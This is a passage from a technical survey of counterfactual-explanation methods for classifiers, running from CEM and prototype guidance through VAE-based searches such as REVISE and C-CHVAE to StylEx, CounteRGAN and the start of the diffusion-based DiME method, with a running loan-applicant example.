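Here s₀ is the model's score for the original class and s₁ is its highest score for any other class. The first term falls until another class leads by κ, then stays constant. The L1 term sets small changes to zero, which keeps the explanation sparse. The squared L2 term mainly discourages large changes to single features. The last term penalises inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

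The search may only add features, so in images of white digits on a black background it can make pixels brighter but not darker. For a pertinent positive, δ may contain only what is already in the image. The first term then favours keeping the original class, and the autoencoder penalty applies to δ alone. Both searches need a value that counts as "absent". Black is an obvious choice for these digits, but a bank balance has no equivalent value.

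The algorithm for a pertinent negative is as follows:

1. Start with no change and c = 0.1.
2. Take a gradient step on every term except L1. Then set changes of at most β to zero, shrink the others by β, and move any forbidden values back into range. Repeat 1,000 times.
3. If the prediction never changed, multiply c by 10. Otherwise, adjust c by averaging. Run nine such searches in total.
4. Among all the steps that changed the prediction, return the one with the smallest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂².

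The last step ignores the reconstruction error, so the autoencoder affects which candidates the search visits but not which of them it returns.

### The loan applicant with a linear autoencoder

The small loan autoencoder projects every applicant onto the line x1 = x2, with a squared error of (x1 − x2)²/2. If γ = 4 and we leave out the L1 term, the best point on the decision boundary minimises

(x1 − 1)² + (x2 − 1)² + 2(x1 − x2)², subject to 3x1 + x2 = 8.

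Substituting x2 = 8 − 3x1 and setting the derivative to zero gives 84x1 = 172, so the counterfactual is (2.05, 1.86). For any γ, the counterfactual income is x1 = (11 + 8γ)/(5 + 4γ).

| γ | Counterfactual | Income minus savings | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.20, 1.40) | 0.80 | 1.26 |
| 1 | (2.11, 1.67) | 0.44 | 1.30 |
| 4 | (2.05, 1.86) | 0.19 | 1.35 |
| 100 | (2.00, 1.99) | 0.01 | 1.41 |

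As γ grows, the answer approaches (2, 2), the nearest approved point on the line, without reaching it. This penalty allows any application that is close enough to the factual, whereas a density threshold rules some out completely.

### Digits, invoices and brain scans

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested CEM on three datasets but used the autoencoder on only one, MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. In one example, the pertinent negative for a 3 was a short horizontal line at the top that would turn it into a 5. With the autoencoder, the highlighted strokes were often thicker and easier to recognise. The researchers showed this with example images and did not measure how often the autoencoder helped.

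The second dataset held company invoices, which a neural network classified as low, medium or high risk. Experts reviewed the explanations for 45 invoices and accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. They accepted 86.6% of the explanations from LIME and 88.2% of those from LRP, two established methods that highlight influential features. For pertinent positives, CEM's lead over LRP amounts to about one invoice. Dhurandhar and colleagues left out the autoencoder here because they considered every combination of feature values reasonable.

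The third test used brain scans from ten people, five of whom the classifier had labelled as autistic. The explanations agreed with earlier findings about brain connectivity in autism, but the classifier was only 61% accurate on a dataset split almost evenly between the two groups. There were too few scans to train an autoencoder. All the pertinent negatives in the three tests changed the prediction, so they were valid. Only the digit images provide evidence that the autoencoder makes them more realistic.

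### Guiding the search with prototypes

The autoencoder in CEM is trained on all classes together, so its penalty doesn't measure whether an input is realistic for its new class. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, give the example of a house valued below £500,000. Adding bedrooms might raise the model's valuation above that figure, but without more floor area, the house would be unlike others in the higher price range. They also show a 5 that CEM's objective had turned into a supposed 3, which the autoencoder reconstructed as a clear 5.

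They therefore pull the search towards a prototype of another class:

1. Use the model to classify a sample of training data, and group the examples by predicted class.
2. For each class except the original, encode its members and find the K codes closest to the factual's code. Their average is the prototype.
3. Choose the class whose prototype is closest to the factual's code.
4. Add the term θ‖e(x′) − prototype‖² to the objective and run the search.

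Suppose the prototype for approved loans has code 2.5. Since the encoder averages income and savings, the prototype term pulls equally on both. Without the classification term, the search would move from (1, 1) along the line x1 = x2 and first find an approved application just beyond (2, 2). The prototype term would not penalise (4, 1), which also has code 2.5, but the reconstruction term would.

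Without a trained encoder, Van Looveren and Klaise use a real record as the prototype. They store each class in a *k-d tree*, which finds nearby records quickly, and take the k-th nearest record in each class. The closest of these becomes the prototype, and the extra term is θ‖x′ − prototype‖². The choice of k can change the prototype. With the approved applicants from the FACE example, k = 1 pulls our applicant towards the unusual record at (2.4, 1), while k = 2 pulls towards the one at (2.2, 2.1).

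The search can move between categories only if they have numerical positions. Van Looveren and Klaise calculate how different two categories are, either from the model's predictions for people in each category or from those people's other features. They then place the categories on a single scale that preserves these differences as far as possible. For education in the Adult census data, this put qualifications in a sensible order. After each change, the algorithm picks the category nearest to the new value.

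The prototype can also replace the classification term, which saves time when the user can obtain predictions but not gradients. Estimating a gradient then takes two predictions per feature, or 1,568 for an MNIST image, whereas the prototype version needs only one prediction per step to check the class. In the MNIST test, 100 steps took 0.53 seconds instead of 54.64. However, the classifier no longer guides the search directly. In the loan example, the counterfactual would stay just beyond (2, 2) even if the bank gave savings three times the weight of income instead of the reverse.

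### Measuring realism with IM1 and IM2

To measure realism, Van Looveren and Klaise introduced two scores that have since become common in the field:

IM1 = ‖x′ − AEₜ(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − AEₒ(x′)‖² + ε)
IM2 = ‖AEₜ(x′) − AE(x′)‖² / (‖x′‖₁ + ε)

They trained AEₜ only on the counterfactual's class, AEₒ only on the original class, and AE on all classes. The small number ε prevents division by zero. An IM1 below 1 means that AEₜ reconstructs the counterfactual better than AEₒ does. A low IM2 means that AEₜ and AE give similar reconstructions.

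The table shows their averages for MNIST, from 1,500 searches per version. Every version includes the L1 and L2 terms.

| Other terms in the objective | Seconds | IM1 | IM2 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 13.06 | 1.56 | 1.65 |
| Classification, reconstruction | 8.40 | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Classification, prototype | 3.06 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Classification, reconstruction, prototype | 2.31 | 1.21 | 1.26 |
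| Prototype | 1.93 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Reconstruction, prototype | 4.01 | 1.19 | 1.27 |

Prototypes improved both scores and cut the search time by 77%, but led to larger changes to the image. The reconstruction penalty helped much less, and adding it to prototypes made both scores slightly worse. Even the best version had an average IM1 above 1, so by this measure its counterfactuals still fitted the original class slightly better than the new one.

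On breast cancer data with 30 features, the k-d tree version reduced the search time from 2.68 to 0.35 seconds and IM1 from 2.07 to 0.94. It tended to change related measurements together, such as the mean and largest radius of cell nuclei, which seems realistic. But this test covered only 19 patients. The speedup is also relative to the same search without prototypes, and *CEL* found the prototype method the slowest of the local methods it compared.

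Later studies cast doubt on the gains in realism. In *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, Schut, Costabello and colleagues (2021) ran the original software on 100 breast cancer cases and got an average IM1 of 2.81. They could not reproduce the original result with 19 cases either. On MNIST, the prototype method scored 1.12, about the same as an adversarial attack at 1.11, although it changed the images more than three times as much. They chose the target digits in advance, which makes the task harder than allowing any other digit.

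Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, checked whether a second classifier agreed with the first about valid counterfactuals. For the prototype method, it agreed on about 38% of digits and 33% of faces. For a version of Wachter's search, it agreed on 48% to 73% of digits, depending on how they scaled the pixels, and on 83% of faces. They used default settings, so tuning might help the prototype method, but the results suggest that many of its counterfactuals depend on quirks of one classifier, much as adversarial examples do.

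Hvilshøj and colleagues found that an almost black image got a better IM2 score than a clear 8, probably because an image with little content is easy to reconstruct. The same prototype counterfactuals had an IM2 of 0.0053 with pixel values scaled from −0.5 to 0.5 and 0.0194 with values from 0 to 1, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. On faces, neither IM1 nor IM2 clearly distinguished good counterfactuals from bad ones.

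Researchers disagree about which score is more reliable. Schut and colleagues dropped IM2 because, unlike IM1, it did not differ significantly between real digits of the target class and random images from EMNIST, another handwriting dataset. *DA-DGCEx* (2021) shows examples in which the less realistic counterfactual gets the better IM1 score and the more realistic one gets the better IM2 score. A few examples are weaker evidence than a statistical test, but they show that a good IM1 score doesn't guarantee a realistic image.

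### Does a low reconstruction error mean that an input is realistic?

Using reconstruction error as a measure of realism has some theoretical support. *ZigZag* (2022) cites work by Alain and Bengio, among others, that connects the error of certain autoencoders to the log-density of the data. For a denoising autoencoder trained with a little noise, the difference between an input and its reconstruction is roughly proportional to the slope of the log-density. The slope is zero both at a peak, where data are common, and at the bottom of a dip between two clusters, so the error can be small in either place.

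Experiments have found that autoencoders can reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained a separate autoencoder on each MNIST digit. The one trained only on zeros reconstructed some other digits better than it reconstructed at least 48% of real test zeros. How reliably reconstruction error distinguished the training digit from other digits varied widely. Given a random image of each, the other digit had the larger error 99.9% of the time for the autoencoder trained on ones, but only 78% of the time for the one trained on eights.

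*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) revisits a proof that a linear autoencoder can reconstruct points arbitrarily far from its training data with zero error. The loan applicant at (50, 50) is an example. Bouman and Heskes show that the same can happen with ReLU networks. Beyond the edge of the data, the units may stop switching on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one and can continue to reconstruct points along a straight line. Sigmoid units are less prone to this, but they can also give low errors between two clusters.

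Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder on images of 4, 5 and 7, then searched its latent space for inputs with low error. One image they found resembled none of these digits but had an error of 0.014, while every training image had an error of at least 8.47. Such failures occurred with only some choices of digits and random starting weights, and some disappeared and returned during training. One region of low error contained only an unusual but recognisable slanted 1. An autoencoder can therefore fail in this way despite good results on ordinary data, though not every one does.

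A smaller latent space may help but does not fully solve the problem. In *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture* (2022), autoencoders with very few latent dimensions turned unfamiliar images into digits, which makes the mismatch visible, while those with enough dimensions produced images that were not digits. But the failures Bouman and Heskes found occurred with only two latent dimensions. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) offers another explanation: unfamiliar inputs often produce weak activations inside a network, which limit how large the reconstruction error can be. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns against treating the error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

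These studies mostly concern anomaly detection, where the autoencoder scores existing inputs. A counterfactual search also changes the input to lower the reconstruction error, so it is more likely to find unrealistic inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs well. The distance terms make remote failures such as (50, 50) unlikely. Failures between clusters are probably more relevant, because a search that stops soon after crossing the class boundary may end up there.

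Denouden and colleagues combined reconstruction error with the distance between an input's code and the average code of the training data. This separated familiar from unfamiliar digits better for eight of the ten training digits, but worse for ones and fives. Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype term similarly keeps the counterfactual's code near those of real examples. The term doesn't completely solve the problem, because an average of several codes may fall in a gap between them.

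### What these methods assume about data and target

CEM and prototype guidance penalise inputs far from the data manifold but still allow them, and the strength of the penalty depends on γ and θ. If the required classification is easier to reach away from the data, the search can accept a worse reconstruction, unlike a search confined to a decoder's outputs. CEM also assumes that one autoencoder can measure how realistic inputs of every class are. Prototype guidance further assumes that an average code, or a single real record, represents the new class well.

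CEM's target is any class other than the original. For one medium-risk invoice, it described what would have raised the risk to high, because that took a smaller change than lowering it. On MNIST, such a search reached some classes far more often than others. With the reconstruction penalty but no prototypes, 2,819 of 5,377 counterfactuals became eights and only 8 became ones. With prototypes instead of the penalty, 606 of 5,206 became eights.

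Prototype guidance steers the search towards the class with the nearest prototype, but the algorithm accepts a counterfactual as soon as the model assigns it to any class other than the original. A user who wants a particular class has to restrict the prototypes to that class and check that the model assigns the counterfactual to it.

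## Searching the latent space of a variational autoencoder

An algorithm can search over the code z and run the classifier only on decoded candidates, instead of penalising unrealistic inputs. An ordinary autoencoder is a poor choice for this because its decoder is trained only on the exact codes of real examples, so training does not constrain its output for the codes between them.

### What a variational autoencoder adds

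A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) trains its decoder on a whole neighbourhood around each code. Its encoder outputs a normal distribution q(z | x), with a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each latent dimension, and training decodes a random code from this distribution. The decoder also outputs a distribution, p(x | z). Training maximises the average over the data of

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

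The first term rewards the decoder for giving the original input a high probability. For numerical features with a fixed spread, this amounts to minimising the squared reconstruction error. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed *prior* p(z), usually a standard normal distribution. In one latent dimension it equals

½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²),

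which is zero only if μ = 0 and s = 1. It grows when a code moves far from zero or becomes very precise. As a result, the distributions of neighbouring examples overlap, and the decoder has to produce sensible inputs throughout the region they cover. The whole expression can never exceed log p(x), so researchers call it the *evidence lower bound*.

The decoder's average outputs g(z) form a surface with as many dimensions as the code, such as a curve for a one-number code or a sheet for a two-number code. Training fits this surface to the data, so it can stand in for the data manifold. However, making the codes less precise also makes reconstruction harder. *CEPAE* (2026), which generates counterfactuals for time series, notes that VAEs often reconstruct their inputs poorly compared with ordinary autoencoders.

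For the loan example we can keep the decoder g(z) = (z, z), although a real VAE would rescale the codes to centre them on zero. A decoded application scores 4z, so the bank approves it when z is at least 2. The nearest approved application the decoder can produce is (2, 2), at a distance of 1.41. Without the decoder's restriction, the nearest is (2.2, 1.4), at a distance of 1.26.

### REVISE

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, introduced REVISE, which minimises

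loss(f(g(z)), target class) + λ d(x, g(z))

over z. Here λ multiplies the distance, whereas in Wachter's objective it multiplies the prediction error. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Encode the factual to get a starting code.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective through the classifier and the decoder, and move z a small step downhill.
3. Decode z. If the classifier assigns the result to the target class, return it. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

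The classifier must be differentiable, and λ must be small enough for the search to reach an approval. Suppose the loss for the loan applicant is ln(1 + e^(8 − 4z)) and d is the squared distance, 2(z − 1)². At the approval threshold, z = 2, increasing z reduces the loss at a rate of 2 and increases the distance penalty, λd, at a rate of 4λ. The search therefore reaches an approval only if λ is below 0.5. Joshi and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation.

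Joshi and colleagues tested REVISE on data about credit-card defaults and compared it with Ustun and colleagues' integer program. REVISE changed a median of nine features, while the sparsest answers from the integer program changed two. For one borrower, the integer program raised the latest payment from $80 to $6,010 and changed the person's marital status, while REVISE made moderate changes to many entries. With a neural network as the classifier, REVISE gave the same borrower a latest bill of $2,060 but a highest bill over the past six months of only $1,549. Joshi and colleagues point out that these figures contradict each other, because the highest bill cannot be lower than the latest one. The decoder had not learned this constraint from the thousands of consistent records in its training data.

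Joshi and colleagues also adapted REVISE to a causal model of infant mortality among twins. Its counterfactuals changed a median of five or six of the 121 features, depending on the training data. One counterfactual removed three of the mother's risk factors but added diabetes.

Their third test used photographs of faces and two classifiers of hair colour. One was deliberately biased by training it on photographs in which every black-haired person was a man and every blond person a woman. REVISE changed the hair colour, and a separate classifier checked whether the person's apparent gender had changed too. It had in 43% of cases for the biased classifier and 17% for the other, which suggests that such counterfactuals can reveal a learned bias. But the paper's appendix describes the two classifiers the other way round, which would reverse the result. Most blond people in the VAE's training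 photographs were also women, so the decoder may have caused some of the changes.

### C-CHVAE

REVISE needs gradients from the classifier. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, avoid this with random sampling. Their method, C-CHVAE, needs only the model's predictions:

1. Encode the factual as z.
2. Draw random codes from a shell around z, at distances between r and r + Δr, starting with r = 0.
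3. Decode each one and ask the classifier for a prediction.
4. If no prediction differs from the original, increase r by Δr and go back to step 2. Otherwise, return the counterfactual whose code is closest to z.

The search stops when it leaves the range of the training codes, and reports that no counterfactual is consistent with the data. This report can be wrong, because random samples can miss a counterfactual. With shells of width 0.4, the loan search finds no counterfactual in the first two shells. The third covers codes from 1.8 to 2.2 and from −0.2 to 0.2, so the search returns a point slightly above (2, 2).

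C-CHVAE treats immutable features as conditions. The encoder and decoder both receive them as inputs, and the decoder produces only the other features. Restoring the old values after decoding would not work. If the applicant's income is fixed at 1, changing (2, 2) back to (1, 2) gives a score of 5, which the bank refuses. But a conditional decoder would learn that people with an income of 1 usually have savings near 1. It would probably never produce the savings of 5 that this applicant needs, so the search would end without an answer.

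The decoder also uses a suitable distribution for each type of feature. In their credit data, Pawelczyk and colleagues used a log-normal distribution for monthly income, which cannot be negative, and a Poisson distribution for counts such as the number of late payments. For categorical features, the decoder gives a probability for each category. The method measures closeness between codes, so nobody has to define a distance between occupations.

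Pawelczyk and colleagues showed the benefit on an artificial dataset of 10,000 points in three clusters, using a classifier that checks only whether x2 is above 6. For one cluster, the integer program and a method called Growing Spheres changed only x2, which moved the points into a corner with no data. C-CHVAE moved most of the points into a populated region. Growing Spheres is a useful comparison because it runs nearly the same shell search as C-CHVAE, but on the inputs themselves.

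On two real credit datasets, C-CHVAE also did best at avoiding outliers, by up to 20 percentage points on one of them. More of its counterfactuals could be linked by a chain of short steps to real, correctly classified members of the target class. But its counterfactuals generally required larger changes, measured by how many percentiles a feature had to move.

Later studies ran both methods on new models and got very different success rates. The table shows the validity reported in *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026), *TABCF* (2024) and *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2025).

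| Dataset | Study | REVISE | C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Markou and colleagues | 54% | 100% |
| Adult | *TABCF* | 84% | 99% |
| Adult | Zhang and colleagues | 81% | 72% |
| Law school | Markou and colleagues | 100% | 100% |
| Law school | Zhang and colleagues | 81% | 99% |
| Credit-card defaults | *TABCF* | 34% | 99% |
| Larger census dataset | Markou and colleagues | 28% | 48% |

The studies reach different conclusions about which method is more reliable, even on the same dataset. The classifier, the VAE and the search settings all affect the result, so a single figure is weak evidence about either algorithm.

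### Changes that nobody asked for

The search starts from the decoded version of the factual, which may already differ from the factual. Suppose an applicant has an income of 2.6 and savings of 0.1. The score is 7.9, so raising income by 0.04 would be enough. The autoencoder encodes this applicant as 1.35 and reconstructs (1.35, 1.35), which scores only 5.4. The search then moves to (2, 2), which would require the applicant to reduce their income from 2.6 to 2 and increase their savings from 0.1 to 2.

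On the credit-card data, most of the distance between counterfactual and factual probably came from reconstruction error rather than from the search. When Joshi and colleagues raised λ from 0.00001 to 10, the average change in the latent code grew about seventyfold, from 0.007 to 0.48, but the average distance stayed between 3,607 and 3,608.

Reconstruction also makes sparse counterfactuals hard to produce, because a decoder rarely reproduces every feature exactly. On a version of Adult with nine features, Markou and colleagues found that REVISE changed 5.5 features on average and C-CHVAE 6.3, compared with 3.5 for a version of DiCE that samples at random. Only 7% of REVISE's counterfactuals and 48% of C-CHVAE's met the rule that age must not fall. Reconstructing someone's age slightly too low breaks this rule, but that can't be the whole explanation, because DiCE has no decoder and only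 12% of its counterfactuals met the rule.

Conditioning on immutable features prevents such changes, but *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) reports that C-CHVAE failed on some tasks where immutable and changeable features were strongly related. It also warns that such relationships are often discriminatory.

Zhang and colleagues avoid decoding altogether. They search for a change δ to the input itself and use the encoder only to check that the new code lies in a dense part of latent space:

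minimise ½‖δ‖² − β log p(e(x + δ)), with x + δ on the decision boundary

Freezing a feature then only requires setting its part of δ to zero. On the Adult dataset, the method's counterfactuals had an average distance of 0.28 over the numerical features, against 0.80 for C-CHVAE and 0.98 for REVISE, and 99% were valid. The classifier in these tests was built on the method's own encoder and trained together with the autoencoder, so a bank that wants to explain an existing model might not get the same gain.

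### Why latent distance misleads

C-CHVAE returns the closest code, which need not decode to the closest input. If the loan decoder were g(z) = (z², z²), a small latent step h would change the application by about 2.8h at z = 1 and by 5.7h at z = 2. In their later work on adversarial examples, Pawelczyk and colleagues use a limit on this stretching. If a decoder never stretches distances by more than a factor L, a counterfactual found within latent radius r differs from the reconstructed factual by at most Lr, although L can be large for a deep network. They also show that C-CHVAE without immutable features has the same objective as an existing adversarial attack, which searches the latent space of another kind of generative model. Searching through a generator therefore doesn't by itself distinguish an explanation from an attack.

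A decoder's local stretching is possible to calculate. In *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) measure latent steps with the matrix

M(z) = JμᵀJμ + JσᵀJσ

where Jμ and Jσ contain the rates at which the decoder's mean and standard deviation change with z. The first part converts a latent step into the distance it covers in the input space. For the decoder (z², z²), it equals 8z². The second part becomes large at the edge of the training codes, because Pegios and colleagues design the decoder so that its uncertainty rises there. Their search multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of M, which discourages steps that stretch a lot or leave the data.

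On Adult, after 100 steps, ordinary gradient descent in latent space had changed 99% of predictions, with an average L1 distance of 3.37. The new search had changed 96%, with a distance of 1.44, and its counterfactuals were much closer to the training data. Part of the gap in distance arises because the ordinary search had gone further past the decision boundary. But after 50 ordinary steps and 150 of the new ones, which gave similar average probabilities for the target class (0.93 and 0.89), the distances were still 2.97 and 1.80.

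### Rare groups

VAE training minimises an average loss, so errors on a small group add little to it. Suppose a few of the bank's applicants are retired people with low incomes and large savings. One of them is at (0.5, 5), with a score of 6.5, and would get the loan with half a unit more income. The autoencoder reconstructs this person as (2.75, 2.75), which the bank would approve, so REVISE stops almost at once. Its counterfactual has the applicant earning 2.25 more and holding 2.25 less in savings.

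The evidence that this happens in practice is indirect. In *VibE* (2025), an analyst found that a VAE trained on celebrity faces had a notably higher loss for people wearing glasses than for the whole dataset. That work concerns images and does not test counterfactuals.

Another warning sign is that people with different profiles may get similar counterfactuals. Zhang and colleagues measured the average distance between different people's counterfactuals. On the Adult dataset, it was 0.17 for C-CHVAE and 0.44 for REVISE, but 1.15 for Wachter's search. On home-loan data, the three methods were much closer, at 0.70, 0.68 and 0.79 respectively, so the problem does not always occur.

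### Class centres in latent space

The VAEs in REVISE and C-CHVAE do not know which inputs belong to which class, so the search has to discover where the target class lies. Jiang and colleagues build this information into the latent space. Their model, L-GMVAE, replaces the single normal prior with several normal clusters and assigns each cluster to one class. It describes an input of class y in three steps:

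p(x, c, z | y) = p(c | y) p(z | c) p(x | z)

The model picks a cluster c at random from the class's clusters, draws a code z from it, and decodes z. The model learns each cluster's centre during training, and the decoded centre serves as a typical example of its class.

To explain a prediction, their algorithm LAPACE encodes the factual as zₓ and draws a straight line to each centre z_c of the target class:

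z(τ) = (1 − τ)zₓ + τz_c, with τ rising from 0 to 1

The method decodes points along the line and checks the prediction for each. If a centre for approved loans has code 3, our applicant's path first reaches an approval at τ = 0.5, where the decoded point is (2, 2), and ends at (3, 3). The applicant can choose between the smaller change at (2, 2) and the more typical profile at (3, 3).

Jiang and colleagues tested LAPACE on four datasets, each with a random forest and a neural network, using five clusters per class. Every decoded centre received the intended prediction, so every path ended in a valid counterfactual. LAPACE scored best on an outlier test throughout, but two methods based on real neighbouring records found counterfactuals closer to the original inputs. When they retrained each classifier 20 times on different selections of the data, the centres always kept their predictions,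 but the first valid points on the paths did so less reliably.

The centres are also perfectly stable, because every applicant with the same target class gets the same five. The drawback is that someone who just missed approval gets the same profiles to aim for as someone who was far from it.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues gave each applicant five random constraints on the features. LAPACE found a valid counterfactual that met them every time, while two versions of FACE succeeded in 74% to 100% of cases. LAPACE can adjust its latent codes by gradient descent to satisfy constraints, but overwriting the forbidden values worked equally well in this test.

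L-GMVAE still had difficulty with categorical features. To check how well it had learned the data, the researchers trained new random forests on records it had generated. These forests were less accurate than forests trained on real records, by less than 3 percentage points on the two purely numerical datasets but by about 13 points on Adult, where seven of the 13 features are categorical.

### How far the search may go and when it stops

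These methods treat the decoder's outputs as the data manifold, but they differ in which codes they allow. REVISE has no term that keeps the code z near the training codes. Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues warn in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* that optimisation can push a code outside the region covered by the prior, where the decoder has had little or no training. C-CHVAE limits the range of the codes, but that range can contain gaps. Markou and colleagues measured average local outlier factors of 16 and 35 for its counterfactuals on two datasets. A normal value is about 1, although a few extreme cases can inflate such an average. LAPACE assumes that a straight line between two good codes passes only through good codes.

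REVISE accepts the first decoded input that the classifier assigns to the target class. C-CHVAE accepts any prediction other than the original, so with more than two classes it needs an extra check to reach a particular one. Neither requires a margin beyond the decision boundary. LAPACE always targets a specified class. The further a user goes along its path, the more the counterfactual depends on what the VAE has learned as typical of that class and the less on the classifier's decision boundary.

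## Image counterfactuals from GANs and diffusion models

Searching for the smallest change to an image that alters a classifier's decision tends to produce the invisible noise of an adversarial example, because the classifier's score usually depends a little on every pixel. A 256 by 256 colour photograph has 196,608 values. Suppose the score is linear, its weights have an average size of 0.01, and each value runs from 0 to 1. Moving every value by one shade (1/255) in the direction that raises the score adds 7.7 points. A visible change such as a smile also alters thousands of values, but some of these changes raise the score and others lower it, so they partly cancel out.

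Some classifiers are trained to resist adversarial attacks. The gradients of these *robust* classifiers are less noisy, so following them can add recognisable features of the target class, as Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) explain in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*. But robust classifiers are generally less accurate, and most classifiers in use are not robust. The methods below therefore leave the classifier as it is and use a generative model to restrict how the image can change.

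### StylEx

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a code into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. As the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, its images move closer to the data manifold, although neither network estimates a density.

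In StyleGAN2, a GAN for realistic images, the code first passes through a long list of *style coordinates*, each of which tends to control one visible attribute, such as the size of a cat's pupils. A GAN trained without the classifier may not reproduce the details that the classifier relies on, however. Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, introduced StylEx, which trains the GAN with the classifier in the loop. An encoder compresses each training image x into a code, and the generator uses the code and the classifier's prediction f(x) to produce a reconstruction x̂. Apart from a standard regularisation term, training minimises

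adversarial loss + reconstruction loss + KL(f(x̂) ‖ f(x))

The last term penalises any reconstruction that gets a different prediction from the original image. The classifier itself stays fixed.

A second algorithm, AttFind, then looks for the style coordinates that move the classifier's score:

1. Take a set of images that the classifier does not assign to the target class.
2. Shift each coordinate up and down in every image, and record how the score for the target class changes.
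3. Discard any coordinate that raises the average score in both directions. Select the one with the largest average effect.
4. Remove the images whose score this coordinate raised by more than a set threshold, and repeat with the rest.

To explain a single photograph, StylEx can rank the selected coordinates by their effect on that photograph, or combine them one at a time until the prediction flips.

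Lang and colleagues measured for how many of 1,000 images they could flip the classifier's decision by changing at most ten coordinates. The table compares StylEx with the same search on a GAN trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | Without the classifier in training | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
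| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Retinal disease | 0% | 100% |

Including the classifier made little difference for faces but was essential for retinal scans, where the signs of disease are small. Without it, the GAN generated only healthy retinas. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that flipping the classifier's decision on 94% of the images required changing 40 coordinates.

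Lang and colleagues also ran a two-part user study. In the first part, participants saw two animations of one attribute changing, then chose which of two further animations showed the same attribute. They were right 92% to 98% of the time for StylEx's coordinates, compared with 65% to 91% for coordinates that an earlier method chose from a standard GAN. In the second part, other participants described each change in one to four words. For all but one of StylEx's coordinates, every description shared a word, such as "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier. These results show that people can recognise the attributes and tell them apart, but not that people became better at predicting what the classifier would do.

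StylEx needs a new GAN for every classifier, which Augustin and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for comparing several large models. As with REVISE, its edits also start from a reconstruction, which may differ from the original image before the search begins.

### CounteRGAN

GANs can also produce counterfactuals for tables. Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and colleagues (2020), in *CounteRGAN*, train a generator G to output the change instead of the whole counterfactual, so that x′ = x + G(x). With D for the discriminator and fₜ for the classifier's probability of the target class, the training objective is

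E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))] + E[log(1 − fₜ(x + G(x)))] + penalty on the size of G(x)

The discriminator is trained to raise this value and the generator to lower it. Without the third term, the generator could output zero, because the original records are already realistic. Outputting only the change also reduces the risk of *mode collapse*, a common failure in which a generator gives nearly the same output for every input.

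Once trained, the generator produces each counterfactual in a single pass. This is called *amortised generation* because one long training run replaces a separate search for each person. Nemirovsky and colleagues report that CounteRGAN produced counterfactuals from 50 to more than 90,000 times faster than existing methods on two datasets.

A second version works without the classifier's gradients. It drops the third term and instead weights each real record by its score fₜ(x) when training the discriminator. Nemirovsky and colleagues prove that with ideal training, and ignoring the size penalty, the generator's outputs follow a distribution proportional to fₜ(x) times the data density. Individual outputs can still be invalid. If half of all applicants score 0.9 and the other half score 0.1, a tenth of the outputs will resemble the low scorers.

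### How diffusion models work

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from images. The noisy version of an image x at step t is

zₜ = √aₜ x + √(1 − aₜ) ε

where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution and aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. A neural network learns to predict ε from zₜ. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, drawing the next image from a normal distribution whose mean μ(zₜ) and variance Σ(zₜ) it has learned.

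The predicted noise also gives a one-step estimate of the clean image,

(zₜ − √(1 − aₜ) × predicted noise) / √aₜ

Suppose aₜ is 0.64, a pixel has the value 0.5 and the noise is 1. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, the estimate of the original value is (1.0 − 0.54)/0.8 = 0.575. At high noise levels, these estimates are blurred because they average over many images that could have produced the same noisy one.

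To make a counterfactual, the algorithm adds only part of the noise to the factual image. The image keeps its coarse layout, and the denoising steps fill in new details. A classifier has to guide these steps towards the target class, but ordinary classifiers are not trained on noisy images, so their gradients are unreliable there.

### DiME

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, solve this problem by running the classifier on a denoised image. Their method, DiME, works as follows:

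1. Add noise to the factual x up to step τ. Use x itself as the first clean image, x̂.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x̂, and use it to shift the next denoising step.
3. Denoise a copy of the result completely, without guidance, to get a new x̂. Return to step 2 until no noise is left.
4. If the final image is not valid, give the classifier more weight and start again.

The shifted step draws the next image from

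zₜ₋₁ ~ N(μ(zₜ) − Σ(zₜ)gₜ, Σ(zₜ))

gₜ = (1/√aₜ) ∇[λ₁ loss(f(x̂), target class) + λ₂ dist(x̂, x)]
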